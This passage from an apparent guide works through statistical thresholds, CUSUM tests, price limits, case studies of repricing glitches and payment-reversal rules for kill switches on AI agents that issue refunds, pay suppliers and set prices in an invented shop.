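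The same protocol also approves a request if any one of an agent's policies allows it, a rule that would be risky for a shop to copy. It suits policies that each grant a separate permission, such as paying one supplier up to $100. But if the shop wrote its $200 cap and its hourly total as two policies, every $60 refund would pass under the cap, and the hourly total would never block anything. Each refund should have to pass every limit.

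The shop also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's spending on AI models. One sample rule emails the user at 90% of a monthly allowance and, at 100%, blocks use until the next month. Another pauses spending for a set number of hours, then lifts the pause automatically. The early warning is worth copying, and so is the gateway's practice of enabling new rules by default, because otherwise someone can forget to switch on a limit without anyone noticing.

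A pause that ends automatically is much less suitable for refunds. If the shop stopped the agent at ten refunds and restarted it at the beginning of each ten-minute window, a runaway agent would issue ten more refunds within seconds of each restart. It would still pay out $3,600 an hour until someone noticed.

### A count threshold for the invented shop

Twelve refunds an hour is an average of two in each ten-minute window. Some windows will have none and some will have five, so the shop needs to know how high the count goes by chance alone.

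The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. With a mean of two:

**chance of exactly x refunds in a window = e⁻² × 2ˣ ÷ x!**

The chance of ten or more refunds in a ten-minute window is about 0.0047%. A year has 52,560 such windows, so a trigger set at ten refunds would trip falsely about 2.4 times a year. The runaway agent would reach ten refunds in 20 seconds and pay out $600, plus whatever it refunds while the stop takes effect.

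This calculation assumes windows that start at fixed times, such as 2:00 and 2:10. A rolling window, which always covers the last ten minutes, also catches a burst that straddles 2:10. But it checks many more ten-minute periods, so a threshold of ten would produce about 16 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 11 cuts that to about three.

If the gate also limits the agent to one refund a minute, at most about ten can get through in a window, however fast the agent proposes them. The trigger should then count proposed refunds instead of those the gate lets through.

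### What happens when refunds come in clusters

Refund requests don't arrive independently. If a delivery van crashes, eight customers might ask for refunds the same afternoon. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) explains that occasional events can cause unforeseen peaks on top of the usual daily pattern.

In a Poisson distribution, the variance, which measures how widely the counts scatter, equals the mean. Counts are overdispersed when their variance is larger than their mean. In *Neural Diffusion Intensity Models for Point Process Data*, Du, Honnappa and Rao (2026) found that ten-minute counts of calls to a large American bank had a variance more than ten times their mean.

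A common model for such data is the negative binomial distribution. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) obtains it by letting the average rate of a Poisson distribution itself vary at random, which gives

**variance = mean × (1 + α × mean)**

where α measures how much the rate varies. Suppose the invented shop's variance is six, three times its mean. Then α is 1, and the chance of at least n refunds in a window is simply (2/3)ⁿ. For ten refunds that is about 1.7%. The same trigger that should have tripped 2.4 times a year now trips about 900 times, or two or three times a day.

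The mistake is easy to make because the Poisson distribution is the textbook default for counts. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) illustrates it with particle counts. Under the Poisson model, an alarm set at six or more particles would go off falsely about once in 239 counts, but the model did not fit because the counts were overdispersed, meaning they varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

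The bank's figure may not apply to a small shop, because under the formula the ratio of variance to mean grows with volume. The bank took up to 300,000 calls a day, or about 2,000 in ten minutes, and at that volume an α of roughly 0.005 is enough to make the variance ten times the mean. With the same α and two refunds per window, a shop's refunds would be almost perfectly Poisson. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) also associates overdispersion particularly with high-volume services such as call centres. The invented shop's ratio of three therefore assumes strong clustering, and a real shop should calculate the ratio from its own records before it trusts any threshold.

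Multiplying a ten-minute threshold by six won't give a sensible hourly one. Du and colleagues explain that when the rate varies at random, the variance of the count grows with the square of the window's length, while the mean grows only in proportion to the length. If a busy spell in the invented shop lasts a whole hour, the hourly count has a mean of 12 and a variance of 156.

### Weighing false trips against missed losses

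The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs over a year:

**yearly cost = false trips × cost of each + real faults × loss before the trip**

Suppose a false trip costs the invented shop $100, as in the supervisor's half-hour stop, and the runaway fault happens once a year. The first column of false trips uses the Poisson model, and the last column assumes that refunds are clustered.

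| Threshold in ten minutes | False trips a year, Poisson | False trips a year, clustered | Loss to the runaway agent | Yearly cost, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | about 900 | $600 | $91,700 |
| 15 | almost none | 120 | $900 | $12,900 |
| 20 | almost none | 16 | $1,200 | $2,800 |
| 25 | almost none | 2 | $1,500 | $1,700 |
| 30 | almost none | 0.3 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

Raising the threshold from 10 refunds to 25 prevents about 900 false trips a year. It adds only $900 to the loss when an agent does malfunction, because the agent reaches 25 refunds in 50 seconds. For a fault this fast, a shop that is unsure how clustered its refunds are should choose the higher threshold.

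The result doesn't depend much on the guess that each false trip costs $100. At $1,000, the cheapest threshold in the table would be 30. The calculation also leaves out a harm that is hard to price, because staff who restore the agent twice a day will soon do so without looking.

Limits can do harm even when they work as designed. In an experiment with agents that pay for online services, *APEX* (2026) found that a daily budget cut spending by 27.3%, or about $150. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the system blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. That is a good result if the blocked purchases were wasteful, but a shop that refused nearly half of its honest refund requests would anger many customers.

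A risk score for each customer could single out members of a protected group, which a limit on the whole refund role doesn't do. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that a fraud model tuned to avoid missed fraud, with no reviewed limit on false alarms, can refuse these customers more often. This can happen even if race and sex aren't inputs, because other data stand in for them. A shop that scores customers should therefore check whose refunds it blocks by mistake.

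### Holidays, recalls and outages

A threshold based on an average week will fail in an unusual one. If refunds triple after Christmas, to a mean of six per window, a trigger set at ten would trip in about 8% of windows, or about 12 times a day, even under the Poisson model.

The threshold should rise, but not in proportion to the mean. At a mean of six, a threshold of 18 gives roughly the same number of false trips as ten does at a mean of two. Tripling it to 30 would let more money out for very little benefit. Any increase should have an end date, so that a Christmas limit isn't still in force in April. The agent must not be able to request or approve the change, and a second person should check it.

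A recall is easier to plan for because the shop knows how many units it sold. If it recalls 400 lamps that sold for $60 each, the refunds should come to no more than $24,000. The shop can give the recalled lamp its own counter, with a limit of one refund per lamp sold, and leave the ordinary threshold unchanged for everything else, so that a burst of faulty refunds on other products can still stop the agent.

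A burst of refunds after an outage may be only a backlog. If the payment provider is down for two hours, about 24 approved refunds will be waiting when it comes back, and all of them may go out within a minute. Counting refunds when the agent approves them, rather than when the provider pays them, keeps this backlog from stopping the agent needlessly. It doesn't help if the agent itself was down, because the agent will then have 30 requests to answer at once. The shop could release those requests to the agent gradually.

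### Catching a slow fault

The count trigger is slow to catch a small fault. Suppose the refund rate doubles to four per window. Under the Poisson model, ten or more refunds then occur in about 0.8% of windows, so the trigger takes about 20 hours on average to trip. By then the shop has paid about 246 extra refunds, worth about $14,800.

The trigger wastes information by judging each window alone. Five refunds in one window mean nothing, but an average of four over several hours means a great deal. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. After each window with x refunds, the shop updates a running score S:

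**S = max(0, S + x − 2.89), and trip when S reaches 16**

The 2.89 comes from the standard formula in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, which divides the difference between the doubled and normal means by the natural logarithm of their ratio: (4 − 2) ÷ ln 2 = 2.89. Because this value lies between the two means, S loses an average of 0.89 per window at the normal rate, which keeps it near zero, and gains an average of 1.11 at the doubled rate.

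If four successive windows have 3, 5, 4 and 6 refunds, the score S rises from zero to 0.11, 2.22, 3.33 and 6.44. A fifth window with one refund lowers it to 4.55. The score is reset to zero whenever it would go negative, because a negative sum only means that recent data look normal, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. Without that reset, a quiet week would push the score below zero, which could delay detection of a later fault.

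The test detects the doubling in roughly two and a half hours, after about $1,800 of extra refunds. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a bound on how often it trips falsely. If the threshold is h on a scale of log-likelihood, a statistical measure of evidence, the average time to a false trip is at least eʰ windows. One point of S equals ln 2 on that scale, so a threshold of 16 gives an average of at least 2¹⁶ (65,536) windows, or about 15 months.

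*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case. This holds if the counts in different windows are independent and the shop knows their distribution both before and after the change. Each assumption can fail in practice:

- The normal mean may be wrong. If it is really 2.2 rather than 2, the guaranteed gap between false trips falls from 15 months to about four weeks.
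- The rate varies over the day. The shop can handle this by subtracting 1.44 times the number of refunds it expects in each window, instead of a fixed 2.89. At night, with an expected 0.5 refunds, it would subtract 0.72.
- Refunds may come in clusters. With a variance three times the mean, the test would trip falsely every two days or so.

Public health researchers face the same problem with clusters when looking for outbreaks. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tests a cusum based on the negative binomial distribution, in the hope of fewer false alarms. For the invented shop, its formula changes the 2.89 to 2.80, and the threshold has to rise from 16 to about 61 to keep the 15 months. Detecting a doubling then takes eight or nine hours, at a cost of roughly $6,100. Even this version assumes that the windows are independent, but a bad batch of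 lamps may bring complaints for days.

The shop still needs the count trigger. If it updates S only at the end of each window, the runaway agent could approve up to 300 refunds, worth $18,000, before the first update.

The two tests also need different responses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, with signals that include a rapid rise in transactions and responses that range from slowing down individual agents to pausing all non-essential activity. In the shop, the runaway fault costs $1,800 a minute, so the count trigger should stop the refund role at once. The doubled rate costs an extra $12 a minute. If a supervisor takes 20 minutes to read a sample of the agent's decisions, the shop loses $240 if the fault is real, and the supervisor may well find that the extra refunds were for a batch of broken lamps. The CUSUM can therefore alert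 a person first and stop the agent only if nobody responds.

### Supplier payments

Statistics help less with supplier payments because there are few of them. Suppose the invented shop pays ten invoices a week, averaging $5,000 each. Waiting for ten bad payments would cost $50,000. But the shop knows in advance what it owes, so it can check each payment against an approved invoice.

A velocity limit caps the number or total value of payments an agent can make in a given time. A fixed limit of $25,000 a day would trip at the end of most months, when many invoices fall due together. A better daily limit is the total of approved invoices due that day, plus a small margin. If $12,000 is due on Tuesday, an agent that tries to send $20,000 that day is making an error, even if it often sends that much.

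Halborn, a security company, describes how an agent can get stuck in a loop in which each payment succeeds but a later step fails, so the agent pays again. A duplicate check should catch this at the second payment, long before a daily limit would. The gate should compare the supplier, invoice number and amount, ignoring spaces and punctuation so that "INV-1047" and "INV 1047" count as the same invoice. If the supplier and amount match but the invoice number differs, the payment may be a duplicate or a recurring charge such as monthly rent, so the gate should send it to a person.

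The strictest rule should apply to the first payment to a new account and the first payment after an existing supplier changes its bank details. Halborn recommends separate limits for new and untrusted recipients. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. In the invented shop, the gate holds such payments until an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file, rather than the one on the invoice. A small test payment offers little protection, because a fraudster will confirm that it arrived. If a day's delay on a $5,000 invoice costs $50, the hold is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong account exceeds 1%.

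### Limits that card networks offer

Card networks have begun to build spending limits for agents into their systems. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users of Visa Intelligent Commerce can set dollar limits, choose merchant categories or ask to approve purchases in real time. These rules load directly into Visa's payment network. VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* adds that Visa receives real-time signals from each transaction, which help it enforce the controls.

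A limit in the network is valuable because neither the agent nor a careless edit to its program can remove it. Visa issues payment tokens specifically for agents, and companies that connect agents to the system must register with Visa. Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to enforce controls that match what the user delegated. Both Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agent payments.

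PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* reports that Visa lists high-velocity automated fraud among the new risks and says it assesses transactions continuously instead of relying on one login. In April 2026, Visa (2026) also announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, then in a pilot with selected partners, which lets businesses accept payments from agents through a single integration.

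All of this mainly protects consumers whose agents shop for them. The invented shop's refund agent sends money to customers, and its payments agent pays suppliers from a bank account. A consumer's $500 limit on a shopping agent doesn't restrict either agent. The shop has to ask its payment provider and bank whether they can enforce a daily limit on total refunds and transfers, and which employee can change it. If they can't enforce a limit, the shop can only set it in the policy gate.

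### Abuse that stays below the limit

Someone who knows or guesses the limits can stay under them. Suppose a group of customers shares a story that reliably gets a refund, and the shop's refunds rise by 10%, or about one extra refund an hour. The CUSUM would take at least four weeks on average to trip, and by then the group could have collected about $49,000. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the test cannot distinguish a 10% rise caused by abuse from an estimate of the normal rate that was 10% too low.

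Refund totals over longer periods are better for finding small leaks. The invented shop expects 2,016 refunds a week, and under the Poisson model most weeks fall within about 90 of that, so an extra 200 would stand out. The excess is harder to see when refunds cluster or sales change. In those cases, refunds as a share of sales and the list of repeated recipients help.

The baseline must not rise with the abuse. If the shop recalculates it every month from the month before, refunds can grow by 10% a month and triple in a year without looking unusual. The Ross River study left a gap of two days between the baseline and the day being tested, so that an outbreak in progress would not immediately count as normal. For slow abuse the gap should be much longer. The shop could compare each month with the same month a year earlier, adjusted for sales, and have someone approve any increase in the baseline.

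No threshold on the total will catch wrong refunds that replace correct ones, such as the four undeserved refunds an hour in the earlier example. If the agent is also refusing honest customers, they may notice first, so a rise in complaints about refusals is worth tracking too.

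## How far may an agent change prices before it is stopped?

A pricing agent can lose money quickly when customers buy at a wrong price. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, an anonymous seller on Amazon's forum describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to see how Amazon's fees would change. Orders came in during that minute, and they shipped even though an account manager had promised to cancel them. An alert after publication would have come too late, so the policy gate should check each new price before customers can see it.

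### Five limits on a price

Suppose the invented shop sells 2,000 products and buys its $60 lamp for $48. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for the goods, is 20%. The shop could set these limits:

| Limit | Setting in the invented shop | What it can catch | What it can miss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling | $48 and $90 for the lamp | A price of zero, or a misplaced decimal point | A cut that stops just above cost | Refuse the change |
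| Largest single change | 10% of the current price | A sudden jump | A slide in small steps | Refuse the change |
| Largest total change | 15% from a fixed reference price of $60, so $51 to $69 | A slide in small steps | A small cut on every product | Refuse the change |
| Products changed | 100 an hour | A bad update that spreads through the catalogue | A costly error on a few best-sellers | Stop the pricing role |
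| Expected gross profit | A fall of $90 an hour | Small cuts that add up | Losses hidden by a wrong cost | Stop the pricing role |

The reference price is the last price a person approved, and the agent can't change it. For the lamp, the $51 limit is tighter than the $48 floor, but the floor is useful because it comes from different data. If somebody enters a reference price of $16 instead of $60, the floor still prevents the agent from setting a price below $48.

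Refusing a single change causes little disruption, because the lamp keeps its old price and the agent carries on with other products. The last two limits detect a pattern across the catalogue in which each change may look fine by itself, so there is no obvious change to refuse. The gate should also stop the role if it refuses prices for, say, ten different products in an hour. That many refusals suggest a fault in the agent or its data, and some of the prices that passed are probably wrong too.

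### Seven cuts of 10%

Suppose the lamp sells slowly and the agent cuts its price by 10% every hour. Each cut is within the single-change limit, which measures from the current price. After n cuts the price is

**$60 × 0.9ⁿ**

and the lamp goes to $54.00, $48.60, $43.74, $39.37, $35.43, $31.89 and $28.70. After seven hours it costs 48% of its original price, and the shop loses $19.30 on every lamp it sells. The agent may have had a sensible reason each time, such as that the last cut hadn't helped.

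The limit on total change refuses the second cut, because $48.60 is below $51. Without that limit, the floor would refuse the third.

This works only if the reference price stays fixed. If the shop's software reset it to the current price every midnight, the agent could cut the price by 15% a day, leaving it at 44% of the original after five days. The price of a high-margin product could fall that far without reaching its floor.

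### A 5% cut on everything

Now suppose an update makes the agent cut every price by 5%. The lamp falls to $57, well within its limits, and so does every other product. But the shop still pays $48 for the lamp, so its gross profit on each one falls from $12 to $9. In general, if sales stay the same,

**share of gross profit lost = price cut ÷ gross margin**

which here is 5% ÷ 20%, or a quarter. At a 10% margin the same cut would take half. The invented shop sells $9,000 worth of goods an hour, for a gross profit of $1,800 if every product has the same margin as the lamp. The cut costs $450 an hour, or $10,800 a day. Like Knight's price limit, which did nothing about the number of orders, a limit on each price does nothing about the number of prices.

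The shop can catch this by adding up the effect of all the agent's changes:

**expected change in gross profit = sum for all products of (new price − reference price) × expected hourly sales**

A limit of $90 an hour in lost profit stops the agent once its 5% price cut covers products that make up a fifth of the shop's sales. If sales are spread evenly across products, the agent reaches the limit of 100 products first, when the cuts are costing only $22.50 an hour. If it starts with the best-sellers, it may reach the profit limit first.

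The formula should keep expected sales fixed, even though lower prices can bring in more customers. At a 20% margin, the shop would have to sell a third more goods to make up for a 5% price cut, and an agent that supplied its own sales forecast could justify almost any cut. An agent with a good case for a broad cut can present it to a person.

The gate should also keep the last approved price of every product, so that after a stop staff can restore them all together.

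### The $23.7 million book

The best-known repricing failure involved two Amazon sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen reports in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that his lab found two new copies, each priced at well over a million dollars. He tracked the prices and found that the seller profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

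Together, the two steps multiplied the price by

**0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268**

so it rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed to $134.97. Nobody knows where the spiral began, but from $134.97 it would have taken about 51 daily rounds to reach the peak.

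Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who wants to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if somebody ordered, so it needed a higher price to cover the cost. Each rule was reasonable alone, but Eisen notes that neither seller's program had a built-in sanity check on its prices.

A 10% limit on single price changes would have blocked the first 27% rise, but a 30% limit would have allowed every rise. A ceiling of twice the normal price would have blocked the third rise, about seven weeks before the peak. The limit on the number of products changed would never have tripped, because only one product was involved. A limit on falling profit would have failed because a $23 million book appears very profitable if expected sales stay the same. The shop should therefore also have the gate flag implausible rises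 in expected profit.

Pricing programs can also drive each other's prices down. If two sellers both follow profnath's rule, each round cuts the price by only 0.34%, far below any sensible limit on single changes. But if they reprice once a minute, the price halves in about three and a half hours. A price floor or a limit on total change stops the fall whatever the rival does.

### An hour of penny prices

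On 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts sellers' prices to match the competition, cut the prices of thousands of products on Amazon's British site to as little as one penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) says the fault lasted from 7 p.m. to 8 p.m. One video game retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. Some sellers had many hundreds of sales during that hour, according to ChannelX (2014).

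Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains that the program was meant never to price below the seller's minimum, but somehow did. The same program set the prices and enforced the limit, so one fault could cause a wrong price and also stop the limit from blocking it.

A minimum price enforced by Amazon would have blocked the first penny price, shortly after seven o'clock. Amazon already had rules for catching likely price errors, but sellers could opt out of all of them at once. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that, the week before the fault, Amazon had announced it would end this blanket opt-out from 14 January 2015. Sellers would then have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would deactivate any listing whose price looked wrong under its default rules. After the fault, RepricerExpress's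 chief executive advised sellers to keep Amazon's pricing alerts switched on.

Whether a limit on the size of each price change would have helped depends on how the prices fell. Fortune (2014) attributed the fault to a self-reinforcing loop, while Channel 4 News reported on the same day that the cause was still unclear. A drop from £20 to a penny in one step would have exceeded any such limit. If a loop had lowered the price in small steps, a limit on total change would have been needed. A limit on the number of products changed would probably have been reached early for sellers with large catalogues.

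The company fixed the fault in about an hour, but restoring the old prices took longer. It was still updating them at 11:08 p.m. and did not announce that the work was largely complete until early Saturday.

### Wrong costs, units and currencies

A limit calculated from a wrong number will also be wrong. Suppose the lamp's supplier sends its costs in cents and then switches to dollars without notice. The shop's software reads $48 as 48 cents, and the floor falls to 48 cents. The gate can easily catch an error this large by refusing any cost that differs from the last invoice by more than, say, 10%.

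Currency errors can be much smaller. If the supplier charges €48 and the software records it as $48, the real cost at $1.15 to the euro is $55.20. The shop then earns $4.80 on each lamp instead of $12, and loses $7.20 on each lamp it sells at the floor price. Nothing in the catalogue looks strange, so to find the error the shop has to compare its recorded costs with what it pays the supplier.

A unit error can leave the price looking normal. In February 2026 the Korean retailer Coupang listed 60 packs of toilet paper, each with 30 rolls, for 28,720 won, or about $19. *Coupang flushes orders after erroneous listing of 1,800 rolls of toilet paper* (Hyeon, 2026) reports that the listing appeared at about 1 p.m. and that by about 5:30 p.m. the company was telling customers it would cancel their orders because of a quantity error. The price came to 16 won a roll, compared with 957 won if the listing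 had been for a single pack. A minimum price per roll would have caught the error before anyone placed an order, while a minimum price per listing might not have. Coupang's AI chatbot confirmed the total of 1,800 rolls when a shopper asked, and a second agent can't check a wrong listing if it relies on that same listing.

Discounts can also bypass a limit on the catalogue price. On 8 November 2025, the Italian retailer MediaWorld offered holders of its loyalty card an iPad Air for €15 instead of €879. Thubron reports in *A retailer sold iPad Airs for $17, now it wants them back* that the company contacted the buyers 11 days later and blamed a technical error. The gate should apply the floor to the amount the customer will pay, after loyalty prices and discount codes.

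In August 2026, a pricing glitch at the Australian supermarket chain Coles set off a rush for 80% discounts on Jack Daniel's drinks, and the chain's website and app crashed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026). A crash like that could also hinder staff trying to correct the price.

These cases show that large retailers still publish prices that a simple price floor would block. We can infer little from them about how often AI agents misprice goods, because Coupang did not explain how its error occurred and MediaWorld's "technical error" could mean almost anything.

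### Price bands in the US stock market

American stock exchanges have used automatic price limits on individual shares for more than a decade. Under the "limit up-limit down" plan, nobody may trade a share outside a band around its reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these widths:

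| Previous closing price | Large companies and some funds | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | The same |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for the first group, and for other shares priced below $3.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest bid to buy rises to $26.25, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 of these 15-second periods but only 10,763 pauses, so about nine in ten were resolved without a pause.

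Cheap shares have wider bands because a few cents are a large percentage of a small price. Percentage limits on a shop's cheap goods raise the same problem. The agent in Anthropic's office shop raised the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95 because demand was high. The change was reasonable, but at 18% it would have broken the invented shop's limits. For cheap goods, the invented shop could allow changes of up to 50 cents, whatever the percentage.

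A shop should not copy the moving reference price. If a share falls by a steady 1% a minute, its five-minute average falls too, so the price never reaches a band set 5% below that average. After an hour the share has lost 45% of its value without triggering a trading pause. Exchanges accept this because many buyers and sellers have agreed on the new price and it may be right, but a shop's new price may reflect only one agent's mistake.

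The bands for overnight trading are closer to what a shop needs. In *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC approved limits that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They use two reference prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., because the close may be out of date by then. The limits are generally 20% below the lower reference price and 20% above the higher one. Reaching a limit does not pause trading automatically, but the main exchange can halt trading in a share for the rest of the night. Five exchanges plan to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*.

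The exchanges use two reference prices and take the wider range, to avoid blocking genuine trades. A shop could use two reference prices to catch bad data instead. For example, it could compare the last approved price with the average price customers paid last month, and ask a person to check if they are far apart.

By default, the exchange operator Cboe moves the price of an order beyond the band to the edge of the band, though traders can choose to have the order rejected instead (Cboe, *Limit Up/Down FAQ*). The shop's gate should always reject prices outside its limits. If it moved them to the nearest permitted price, a faulty agent that tried to price the whole catalogue at zero would cut every price by 10% on its first attempt and by a total of 15% after its second. At a 20% margin, the first attempt would remove half of the gross profit, and the two together would remove three quarters.

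Cboe also rejects all orders for a new share listed on another company's exchange until it receives the share's price bands. The shop can apply the same rule to new products by letting the agent set a price only after somebody has entered a cost and a reference price.

### Clearance sales and rising costs

Sometimes the right price is outside every limit. Suppose the supplier discontinues the lamp and the shop wants to sell its last 400 at $30, which is half price and $18 below cost. Loosening the limits for the whole catalogue would be dangerous, so a manager enters an exception for this one product, with a minimum price of $30, a maximum of 400 units and an end date. The manager knows before approving it that the shop can lose at most $7,200 (400 × $18). When the exception expires, software outside the agent restores the normal limits and removes any price that breaks them.

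A storewide sale would trip both limits that stop the role. Staff can avoid this by scheduling the sale prices themselves and having the gate count only the agent's changes.

Rising costs are harder to plan for. In early 2026, as memory and other computer parts were getting more expensive, Corsair's website listed a PC for $4,299.99 that a customer said he had just ordered for $3,499.99, a rise of 23%. HotHardware's *Corsair Accused Of Cancelling $3499 PC Order Only To Relist It* reports that Corsair gave an explanation and promised to make the customer whole. Corsair had also mistakenly listed an out-of-stock memory kit at its old price and cancelled the resulting orders. A limit on price changes can keep an outdated price in place when it needs correcting.

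Suppose the lamp's cost jumps from $48 to $62. The shop now loses $2 on each lamp even though the price hasn't changed, so the gate should recheck the floor whenever a cost changes. To get back to a 20% margin, the agent would have to charge $77.50, which is 29% above the reference price. The gate blocks that increase and sends it to a person for approval. In the meantime, the agent can raise the price to $69 in two steps, which at least ends the loss.

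Approving each price change separately is slow when a supplier raises hundreds of costs at once. At a minute each, 600 products would take ten hours. A manager can save time by checking the supplier's notice and a sample of the new prices, then approving one rule for the whole group, such as a rise of up to 25% on that supplier's products until Friday.

Once the manager has approved a higher price, it becomes the new reference, but the shop should be careful about advertising discounts from it. In May 2026 an Australian court found that Coles had misled shoppers by advertising discounts too soon after raising prices, even though higher supplier costs made the increases commercially justifiable. The Straits Times' *Australian court finds grocery chain Coles misled shoppers in discount lawsuit* (2026) reports the judge's view that the discount tickets would not have been misleading if Coles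 had charged the higher price for at least 12 weeks. A pricing agent that raises a price on Monday and advertises "15% off" on Thursday could mislead shoppers in the same way while staying within all five of the shop's limits.

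## What happens to refunds, payments and orders already under way?

Banks, card networks and warehouses carry on with instructions that an agent sent before the kill switch tripped, even if, as Gulf News warns, a quiet dashboard suggests that the problem is over. What a shop can still cancel depends on the type of payment and how far it has got:

| What is under way | What the shop can still do | Who does it | Until when |
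|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment, authorised | Cancel it | The shop | Capture, or about a week, when the hold usually lapses |
| Card payment, captured | Cancel it at some providers, refund it at others | The shop | The start of settlement, often the same night |
| Card payment, settled | Refund it | The shop | The provider's limit for refunds |
| Card refund, sent | Sometimes cancel it | An employee, on the provider's website | A very short time after sending |
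| Euro bank transfer, not settled | Cancel it | The shop's bank | Settlement between the banks |
| Euro bank transfer, settled | Ask for the money back | The shop's bank | Ten banking days for a duplicate |
| American ACH transfer | Send a reversal, which may fail | The shop, through its bank | Five banking days after settlement |
| Instant payment | Ask for the money back | The shop or its bank | Too late to cancel within seconds |

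### Card payments

When a customer pays by card, their bank first authorises the payment, which reserves the money without handing it over. The shop then captures the payment, which claims the reserved money, and settlement moves the money between the banks. Capture can happen days after authorisation, for example when the goods leave the warehouse.

Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* lists a seven-day hold for most online card payments. If the shop doesn't capture the payment in that time, the customer gets the money back. PayPal's *Statuses* lists eight days for most Visa payments and 30 for Discover, so a shop should use its own provider's figures.

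Providers also differ on whether a shop can cancel a payment after capturing it. PayPal allows this while the payment is waiting for the nightly settlement, but Adyen, a Dutch provider, does not allow it at all (*Cancel*). If staff dealing with an emergency don't know which stage a payment has reached, they can send Adyen a single "reversal" request, which cancels or refunds the payment as needed. This option excludes payments captured in several parts.

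### Refunds

A refund is a separate transaction, and the customer sees the money about five to ten business days later, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes only "a very short window" for cancelling card refunds, and an employee has to cancel each one by hand on Stripe's website. Software can cancel only refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something, such as supply bank details, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*. So a shop using Stripe can't program its kill switch to cancel the runaway agent's 330 refunds. At 20 seconds each, one employee would need 110 minutes to go through them, and by then it would probably be too late to cancel most of them.

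A much better option is to hold every approved refund in the shop's own queue for 15 minutes before sending it. Customers who already wait a week for their money will hardly notice. In the runaway fault, the stop took hold after 11 minutes, so if it had also frozen the queue, none of the $19,800 would have left. The shop would still owe an explanation to customers the agent had told to expect a refund.

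Pending refunds can also go through after the agent is stopped. Stripe pays refunds from the shop's available balance, and if that runs out, it keeps card refunds pending until the balance recovers. A runaway agent could empty the balance in the afternoon, and the next morning's sales would then pay for more of its refunds.

### Bank transfers

Under the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024), only the payer's bank can start a recall of an ordinary euro transfer, and only because of a duplicate, a technical problem that produced a wrong transfer, or fraud. The bank has ten banking days to start one for the first two reasons and 13 months for fraud. If the banks haven't settled yet, the recall cancels the transfer. After settlement, the recall becomes a request, which the recipient's bank has 15 banking days to answer. That bank may need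 the recipient's permission to take the money back, and it refuses if the account is empty or the recipient doesn't reply.

Some of an agent's mistakes, such as paying a genuine invoice for goods that never arrived, fit none of the three reasons. In these cases, the payer's bank can send a weaker request, which depends on the recipient's consent. The bank has to warn the payer that the money may not come back. Staff should deal with duplicates first because of the ten-day limit. They should also check the details carefully, because the rules allow only one recall per transfer.

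French banks can reverse large batches of wrong transfers through a faster procedure that debits the recipients automatically. *AOS SCTR Short Presentation*, from the French banking standards body CFONB, limits this procedure to technical errors by banks and other payment firms, so it would not cover a shop whose agent sent a thousand duplicate payments.

In the United States, ordinary transfers go through the ACH network. Under Nacha's rules for the network, permitted reasons for reversing a transfer include a duplicate, a wrong recipient and a wrong amount, and the reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. *ACH Reversals*, by Increase, a company that sells access to payment networks, adds that the sender must act within 24 hours of noticing the error.

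An ACH reversal is a second transfer in the opposite direction, so it can fail. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) states that the recipient's bank does not have to process it. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) answers a question about a business that sent duplicate payments by mistake, reversed one, and had the reversal returned because the recipient's account had too little money. The business could try again, but only within the same five days.

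### Instant payments

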